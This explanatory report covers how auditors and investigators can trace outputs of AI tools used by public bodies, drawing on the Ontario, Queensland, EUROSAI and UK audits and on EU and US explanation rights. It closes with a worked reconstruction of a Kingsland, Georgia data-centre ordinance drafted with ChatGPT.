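This comparison tests whether the conversation supports each statement in the notes, since the recording contains everything the doctor and patient said. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. The phrase is common in medical notes, so the model may have picked it up in training, much as the benefits assistant learned to end sentences about reviews with a number of days. The evaluators didn't have to find out whether it had, because the recording was enough to show that the statement was unsupported.

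Two recordings can't show how often scribes make mistakes in practice. The vendors also produced the notes themselves, out of the evaluators' sight, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors point out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the selection, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy more weight.

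The auditors had much less information about ordinary chatbots. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only chatbot website the government had approved, accounted for about 6 per cent of chatbot use. The government's monitoring software recorded which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but not what they typed or uploaded. Copilot Chat's data-protection feature also deletes prompts and answers after a certain time. This protects privacy, but an investigator who receives a complaint a year later may have no prompt or answer to trace.

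The auditors did not trace any chatbot's answer, and for most of this use, doing so would have required the conversations from employees' own accounts. McGrath writes in *Should the province feed your personal information to an AI chatbot?* that the auditor general's office also uses language models in its work. The office should therefore keep the same records it would want from a ministry.

### Queensland's unused dashboard

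The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined QChat, a chatbot that the Australian state's government built for its employees using OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. QChat recorded 383,000 conversations between February 2024 and June 2025, 72,000 of them from the transport department.

That department had a dashboard showing how much its staff used QChat and for what kinds of conversation, but did not use it to monitor them. Customer services, the department that runs QChat, also held data on content safety but had not shared it with the other departments. It agreed to share the data by the second quarter of 2026.

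The auditors' findings on QChat concern these controls, not the sources or accuracy of particular answers. A department that checked its dashboard every day would learn only what staff were using QChat for. To find out how often the answers were wrong, someone would have to read a sample of conversations and check the facts. If 1 per cent of the 72,000 conversations contained a false statement, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

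According to the audit, a QChat answer depends on the employee's question, safety prompts, instructions about context and tone, and optional prompts that each department can write. A department can use its own prompts to supply current facts that the model may not know, but the transport department had not written any. To trace an answer, an investigator would need all of these inputs as they stood on the day of the conversation.

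### What European and UK auditors ask

In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 national audit offices compared how well their governments had prepared for AI. EUROSAI is the European association of these offices. Israel's State Comptroller led the work, and Lithuania's audit office, which took part, has published the report.

The evidence consists largely of answers to 92 shared questions, though some countries could not answer all of them. None of the questions requires tracing a model's individual answer. The results are mostly counts of policies and practices. For example, two of nine countries required developers to check public systems for bias before use, and one of six named explicit human oversight among its ways of handling ethical risks.

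EUROSAI nevertheless warns that nobody can vouch for an AI system unless they can reconstruct how it arrived at an output, particularly a wrong one, and it recommends audit trails. That is a sensible aim, but a government could answer all 92 questions well without ever reconstructing an output.

An auditor also has to know which systems exist. Estonia's contribution to the European report describes a national list of more than 130 AI projects that nobody had updated for two or three years. When Estonia's audit office surveyed 58 organisations, the 48 that replied had fewer than 30 systems in active use. Several specialists doubted that everything on the list was AI. Queensland's transport department had no central list.

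The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is advice for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies, so it examines no system and traces no answers. It suggests asking whether the organisation has:

- documented principles on transparency and traceability
- assurance about where its data came from, its quality, and whether the organisation may lawfully use it
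- clear accountability for AI, including AI inside products it has bought.

The last of these matters because office software increasingly runs AI in the background, sometimes without users noticing. If the benefits office's word processor had suggested "about two weeks", the suggestion would not appear in the assistant's log.

A committee would learn more from tracing one letter than from reading a public body's principles on traceability, because a body can have excellent written principles and still be unable to trace anything. The committee could pick a letter from last month and ask to see everything the model received, what it wrote and who changed the text.

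### When people have a right to an explanation

The person who receives a decision may also have a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested her credit was good.

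The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The complexity of the system did not remove the duty to explain it. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

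A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Investigators use the same kind of test on a model's context, changing the data and comparing the results. Suppose a language model had refused the housing claim by itself. The office could run it 20 times with the claimant's real savings and 20 times with lower savings. If the model refused the claim in all of the first runs and only one of the second, the office could truthfully tell her that her savings had decided the outcome. It would not need the training data, but it probably could not rely on the model's stated reasons, because they may not describe the procedure the model actually applied.

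Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with AI's help. Someone affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

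*EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the exceptions to the right to an explanation, which include safety systems in critical infrastructure and cases where EU law already provides for an explanation. The wording of that right does not require the organisation to name the documents behind an output. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A letter saying only that "an AI system supported this decision" would not meet that standard.

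The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear. Before this year's amendment to the Act, the right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, still includes the right. But the amendment postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so an office might argue that the right is postponed too.

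The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum provides these remedies instead of a right to an explanation of the model's output.

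How the benefits office uses its assistant would therefore determine which rules apply:

| What the assistant does | GDPR explanation | AI Act explanation | US high-impact rules, for a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words a letter after a caseworker has decided | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Recommends a refusal, and a caseworker decides | Not if the caseworker makes a real choice | Probably, once the right applies | Yes, if the recommendation is a principal basis for the refusal |
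| Refuses the claim by itself | Yes | Only if EU law doesn't already provide for one | Yes |

The letter of 5 March belongs in the first row. Probably none of these rules would give the claimant a right to know where "about two weeks" came from, even if she relied on it.

### Does accountability require sources?

Some people hold that officials must be able to show where an answer came from. EUROSAI's call for outputs that auditors can reconstruct gives this view some support, though it doesn't ask for a list of training documents. The benefits office can show where the 21-day deadline came from by producing the saved policy and the result of a removal test. It can't say which pages the model learned about means-testing from, but it can find the regulation that makes savings count. It can't produce any evidence of where the ten working days came from.

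The outcome depends on whether "sources" means documents that support the answer or documents that influenced it. If the office had to prove influence, it would have to delete the sentence about means-testing, although the sentence is true and the claimant needs it. Requiring support would be better, because the office would keep that sentence and delete the unsupported review time. Support is also easier to show, since a caseworker can do it without access to the model's weights or training data.

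Others would treat the model like a human adviser. Nobody asks a caseworker where they first learned that housing support is means-tested, but we expect the office to keep records, give reasons that a person takes responsibility for, and check how its decisions turn out. Ontario's minister for public service delivery, Stephen Crawford, relied on human review in his response to the audit, saying that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026).

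A review may achieve little, as the letter of 5 March shows. The caseworker changed "ten working days" to "two weeks", which shows that a person read the sentence, but the claim had no more support than before. If an auditor asked why the claim was made, the caseworker could only reply that the assistant had written it. Doctors who use an AI scribe are better placed to check its notes because they heard the conversation. But Ontario did not require them to confirm in the software that they had checked the notes, and an omission is easy to overlook.

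Review works much better when the reviewer has independent evidence. Queensland also uses AI to detect drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seat belt. In 2024, the system made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at the company that runs it. These reviewers sent 137,000 to the state's revenue office, where two people check each one. The office issued 114,000 fines.

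People rejected about 95 per cent of the cases at the first review. They could check each photo themselves without knowing why the software had picked it out. A driver who disagrees with the decision can go to court. A caseworker who reads "ten working days" can't make a similar check unless the office publishes its review times.

The office could catch that error without tracing the figure's source, by comparing its letters with its case records and finding that reviews usually took six weeks. But the comparison with a human adviser has limits. A caseworker who guessed can usually admit it when asked, while a model's report of what it relied on is often wrong. A caseworker's mistaken belief also affects only their own letters, whereas a model may give the same wrong figure to every caseworker who uses it.

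A stricter position is that public bodies shouldn't use models for consequential decisions if nobody can explain them. Ontario's AI directive comes close to this, since it tells ministries to choose products that can show their reasoning or confidence. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province had nevertheless bought an identity-checking system that did not show how it reached its decisions and whose maker keeps its workings secret.

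Taken literally, this position would rule out every large language model now in use. Even Anthropic's researchers, with full access to their own model, got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ruling out these models may be acceptable for deciding who receives housing support, because an ordinary program can apply the income and savings limits and show each step.

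The letter is harder to classify. The office had already refused the claim, so the letter didn't decide anything. But if the assistant had written "a month" instead of 21 days, the claimant could have missed her deadline and lost the review. A ban that covers only formal decisions would leave this risk in place, but extending it to every letter would prevent a lot of harmless drafting.

The benefits office would do better to base its rule on the kind of statement. An ordinary program can calculate the deadline of 24 March and insert it in the letter. The caseworker can attach a supporting document to every other factual claim and delete any claim that has none. The model can still choose the wording. This rule would have kept the means-testing sentence and removed the two weeks, whatever the model had relied on.

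### Matching the trace to the audit question

An auditor should decide which question they want to answer before asking for technical evidence, because a trace can be strong evidence on one question and almost worthless on another.

| Audit question | Trace that could answer it | Access needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools do staff use? | Network logs and a list of systems | The office's own records | Good for websites, poor for AI built into other software |
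| What did the model receive and write? | The full saved entry, including hidden instructions | The office's and supplier's logs | Strong if the entry is complete |
| Is each statement in the letter supported? | A document that states the same thing | The letter and the right version of each document | Strong, but doesn't show what the model used |
| Did the policy or a hidden instruction affect the answer? | Repeated runs with and without it | The saved context and the same model version | Strong if the difference is large; weaker if the model has changed |
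| Did the model's training data include this wording? | A full-text search | The training data, or a supplier willing to search it | Strong for an exact match; weak if nothing turns up |
| Which training documents influenced the answer? | Influence scores, then retraining without the documents | Weights, training data and a lot of computing | Weak from scores alone; better for groups after repeated retraining |
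| Did the model guess? | Changes to its internal features | Weights and specialist tools | Weak at present |
| Did an official check the answer? | Edits, attached sources and a stated reason | The case file | An edit is weak evidence; an attached source is much better |
| How often are the letters wrong? | A random sample compared with the rules and case records | Letters and outcomes | Strong for the error rate; says little about an unchecked letter |

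The auditor could start with the last question and draw the sample from all the letters the office sent, not just those that led to complaints. They could then check each factual statement for support, which would leave only a few letters that need further work. For those, they could ask for the full saved entry and repeat the conversation without the uploaded file or the system prompt. If the same unsupported review time appeared in letters by several caseworkers, the auditor would have good reason to ask the supplier to search its training data, starting with the examples it used in post-training.

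## A worked example: tracing a city ordinance written with ChatGPT

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, offers a real text to trace, unlike the invented benefits office. In March 2026 its council passed rules for data centres that ChatGPT had mostly written. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reconstructs how this happened from the chat history of the city manager, Lee Spell.

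Steven Hsieh, a reporter for Transformer, sent more than 150 public-records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used in writing laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell exported the history of his free ChatGPT account, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Sanford had already obtained thousands of pages of chats from officials in Washington State, but having one official's whole history makes it easier to follow a text from the first prompt to the vote.

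On 23 December 2025, Spell pasted in rules that DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, had proposed for data centres. His prompt was "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia", and ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the finished ordinance 3-0 on 9 March, without a public hearing.

Eleven days later, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park open to data centres, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). He withdrew the request in May, when the city was already reconsidering its rules. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

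### Which draft went into the chat

DeKalb revised its proposal several times, so an investigator first has to find out which version Spell used. The pasted text in the export should show which one. If that text is missing, the buffer widths can help narrow down the version. The July draft from DeKalb County (2025) required a 75-foot buffer next to non-industrial land. The November draft, in DeKalb County's *Application of the Director of Planning and Sustainability to amend Chapter 27* (2025), raised this to 100 feet, and the 2 December version, DeKalb County's *An Ordinance to Amend Chapter 27, Article 4 and Article 9* (2025), kept it at 100 feet.

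Kingsland's ordinance also required 100 feet, according to the summary in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), so Spell probably pasted one of the two later drafts. The December draft added a 500-foot distance from parks and trails and allowed generator testing only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If either rule is in the full text of Kingsland's ordinance, the December draft is the likely source.

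Knowing the source also lets a reader check how much scrutiny the text had received. DeKalb's five community councils had reviewed its proposal twice by November. In August two of them voted against it, and in October four asked for a delay, one because it had no final draft to read. DeKalb County's *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025) shows that the county was still working on its rules a week before Spell's prompt. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* records that the county's board voted the proposal down on 23 June 2026. By then, Kingsland had adopted rules based on a DeKalb draft.

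### Sorting the provisions

The table compares the ordinance, as News4JAX and Raw Story describe it, with DeKalb's two later drafts and Spell's opening prompt. The middle column is documented, and the last column is inferred.

| Provision in Kingsland's ordinance | What the documents show | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres only in light or heavy industrial zones, with a special land use permit | Both drafts have this rule | Carried over |
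| 500 feet from residential zoning, 300 in some cases, and a 100-foot buffer next to non-industrial land | Both drafts have all three distances | Carried over |
| Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water | Both drafts require it | Carried over |
| Day and night noise limits, and limits on generator testing | Both drafts have such limits | Probably carried over, if the numbers match |
| A separate ordinance for Kingsland | The opening prompt asks for one, while DeKalb's text amends its own zoning code | Requested |
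| The city manager may waive closed-loop cooling | DeKalb's cooling rule has no exception, and the opening prompt doesn't ask for one | In neither, unless a later prompt asked for it |
| State environmental permits, where they apply | The November draft asks for a water plan but doesn't mention state permits | In neither, with the same reservation |
| Plans for building in phases | The November draft doesn't ask for them | In neither, with the same reservation |

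The ordinance's most conspicuous mistake is the heavy industrial zone, since Raw Story reports that Kingsland's code has no such district. DeKalb has a heavy industrial district, called M-2, and the July, November and December drafts all name it. ChatGPT most likely kept it because Spell had asked for a rewrite of DeKalb's text, rather than inventing it.

That inference is strong but not certain, because many zoning codes have a heavy industrial district and the model could have learned the phrase in training. The distances are better evidence of copying, since a model would be unlikely to produce the same three by chance. An investigator should also check whether Kingsland's code provides for a special land use permit, because that term appears in DeKalb's drafts too.

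Transformer credits ChatGPT with writing and editing most of the document, including the standards for water and noise and the rules on generator testing. But both DeKalb drafts already limited noise at the property line to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, and generator testing to ten hours a month. If Kingsland's figures are the same, the standards came from DeKalb's planners, though ChatGPT may have written the sentences that state them.

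The waiver deserves the closest look because it gave power to the official who was running the chat. Spell may have asked for it, ChatGPT may have added it unasked, or someone may have typed it into the document between December and March. Raw Story reports the power but not where it came from. The quickest test is to search the session for "waive" and check whether the word first appears in Spell's text or ChatGPT's. If it appears in neither, the investigator should look at later versions of the document outside ChatGPT.

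A later DeKalb draft complicates the search because two of its provisions roughly match Kingsland's waiver and phasing plans. It allowed other water-saving cooling equipment if the county's water department approved, and it described large sites as built in one or more phases. Spell could have used this draft as well, but only if DeKalb published it before 9 March.

### The water fees

The fees that the city's water superintendent questioned are in a different ordinance, on backflow, which is water running back from a customer's pipes into the public supply. Downing reports that the superintendent didn't recognise one fee and called another a mistake. The mistake is probably the $25 annual registration fee, which the superintendent thought should have been a one-time charge, according to Raw Story.

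The backflow package grew through documented exchanges in which ChatGPT offered to expand a draft into a complete ordinance, prepare a resolution on fees and produce guidance for staff. Spell answered "yes" to each offer. He therefore agreed to a fee resolution, but this doesn't show who chose the amounts. DeKalb's data-centre proposal provides no evidence about these fees.

An investigator can look for the first appearance of "$25" in the session. If Spell typed or pasted it, the investigator can then check whether his text said "annual". If the city already charged a one-time $25 fee, the amount may have come from a city document, and only the word "annual" needs explaining. If the figure first appears in one of ChatGPT's replies, and no file or web search supplied it, the model may have produced a typical fee, as the benefits assistant did with "ten working days". The superintendent's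 unfamiliar fee needs the same search, and neither fee can be assigned to any of the three groups until its search is done.

### What the other methods could add

Suppose the full session shows that Spell never mentioned state permits, but ChatGPT's first draft included them. The requirement would have come from training, from hidden instructions or notes that the export may not include, or from a web search. The methods from earlier sections could narrow this down only slightly.

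| Method | What it could add for the state permits | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the prompt again | How often the permits appear without a request | The export may lack the model version and system prompt, and OpenAI may have retired the model |
| Scoring parts of the pasted text | Which DeKalb passage made the permits more likely | An outsider can't get log-probabilities for the saved answer |
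| Checking sources | Whether Georgia's rules support the requirement | Nothing, but support doesn't show what the model used |
| Searching the training data | Whether another ordinance has the same wording | Only OpenAI can search ChatGPT's training data |
| Estimating influence | Which training documents made the wording more likely | It needs the model's weights and training data |
| Looking at the model's features | Whether the model recalled a rule or filled in a familiar pattern | It needs the weights and suitable tools |

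Running the prompt again is the most practical of these for an outsider. The investigator could give a current ChatGPT model the December draft and Spell's prompt 20 times, then repeat this with every mention of Georgia changed to Florida. If most of the first 20 drafts required permits from Georgia's environmental agency, and most of the second 20 required them from Florida's, the model would be combining the state's name with something it learned in training. This result would make the same explanation plausible for December 2025 but couldn't confirm it, because the free service probably ran a different model then.

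One could run the same test on the heavy industrial zone by deleting every mention of it from DeKalb's draft. If the zone no longer appears in the new ordinances, it probably came from DeKalb's text. If it still appears, training may have contributed too.

A researcher could use an open model in place of ChatGPT where a method needs log-probabilities, and search Olmo's training data to see whether the permit wording is common. Both results would be evidence about a model other than ChatGPT. As with means-testing, even OpenAI might find no single training document to name as the source.

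Searching the chat export is much easier. Transformer estimates that some, if not most, of the language in a randomly chosen recent Kingsland ordinance comes from ChatGPT. Anyone with the export could test this by searching its 1,974 sessions for sentences from every ordinance the city has adopted since November 2023. Finding a sentence in a ChatGPT reply dated before the vote would be good evidence that the wording passed through the chatbot. The investigator would still have to check whether Spell had pasted the sentence in first.

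### Failures that need no technical test

The record shows that the city reviewed the drafts only lightly. It approved the backflow package almost unchanged two weeks after the chat, including a fee that its own water superintendent thought was wrong. The draft data-centre ordinance referred to a zone that the city doesn't have, and nobody removed it before the vote. Spell's "yes" replies are weaker evidence, because he could have read each draft carefully before asking for the next. Audit offices elsewhere have mostly examined policies and controls, but here anyone who talked briefly with the superintendent and checked the zoning code would have found both errors.

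The council also seems to have voted without knowing how the text was made. Spell submitted the ordinance, and before the vote one member praised it as "really good work" while saying they didn't know who had put it together. That remark is evidence about only one member. If members had known that the text was a chatbot's rewrite of another county's unfinished proposal, they would have had an obvious reason to compare it with Kingsland's own code.

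The missing hearing is a separate problem. Raw Story reports that Spell learned of it in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The prompt shows that he was worried about how the email would read, but not that he thought the city had broken the law. An investigator would need the email he sent to know what he told her.

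Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, states as fact that leaving out the hearing violated state law. Georgia does require a hearing before zoning decisions, but Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one, and a chat log cannot settle that question. There is also no good reason to blame ChatGPT for the omission, since doubts about whether an ordinance was passed legally can arise whoever drafts it. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025) describes another Georgia county that withdrew its rules because of such a doubt.

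Spell's reply to Hsieh was mainly about time. Kingsland has a small staff, and he often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He said ChatGPT let him hand off routine tasks and "get out in the field" to help manage construction projects. In the city's public notice about the ordinance, he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that he himself recommended a moratorium on data centres.

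His explanation of the drafting is reasonable, because a small city can sensibly start from a larger county's rules and a chatbot can adapt the wording faster than a busy manager. But his explanation doesn't cover why nobody checked the zones and fees, which would have taken far less time than writing the ordinances. Spell deserves credit for releasing a record that other governments refused to provide or had yet to find. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* describes a North Carolina rule like King County's, under which work-related prompts and outputs are public records. In Kingsland, the evidence was in the history of a free account, and Spell could have lost it by deleting a chat.
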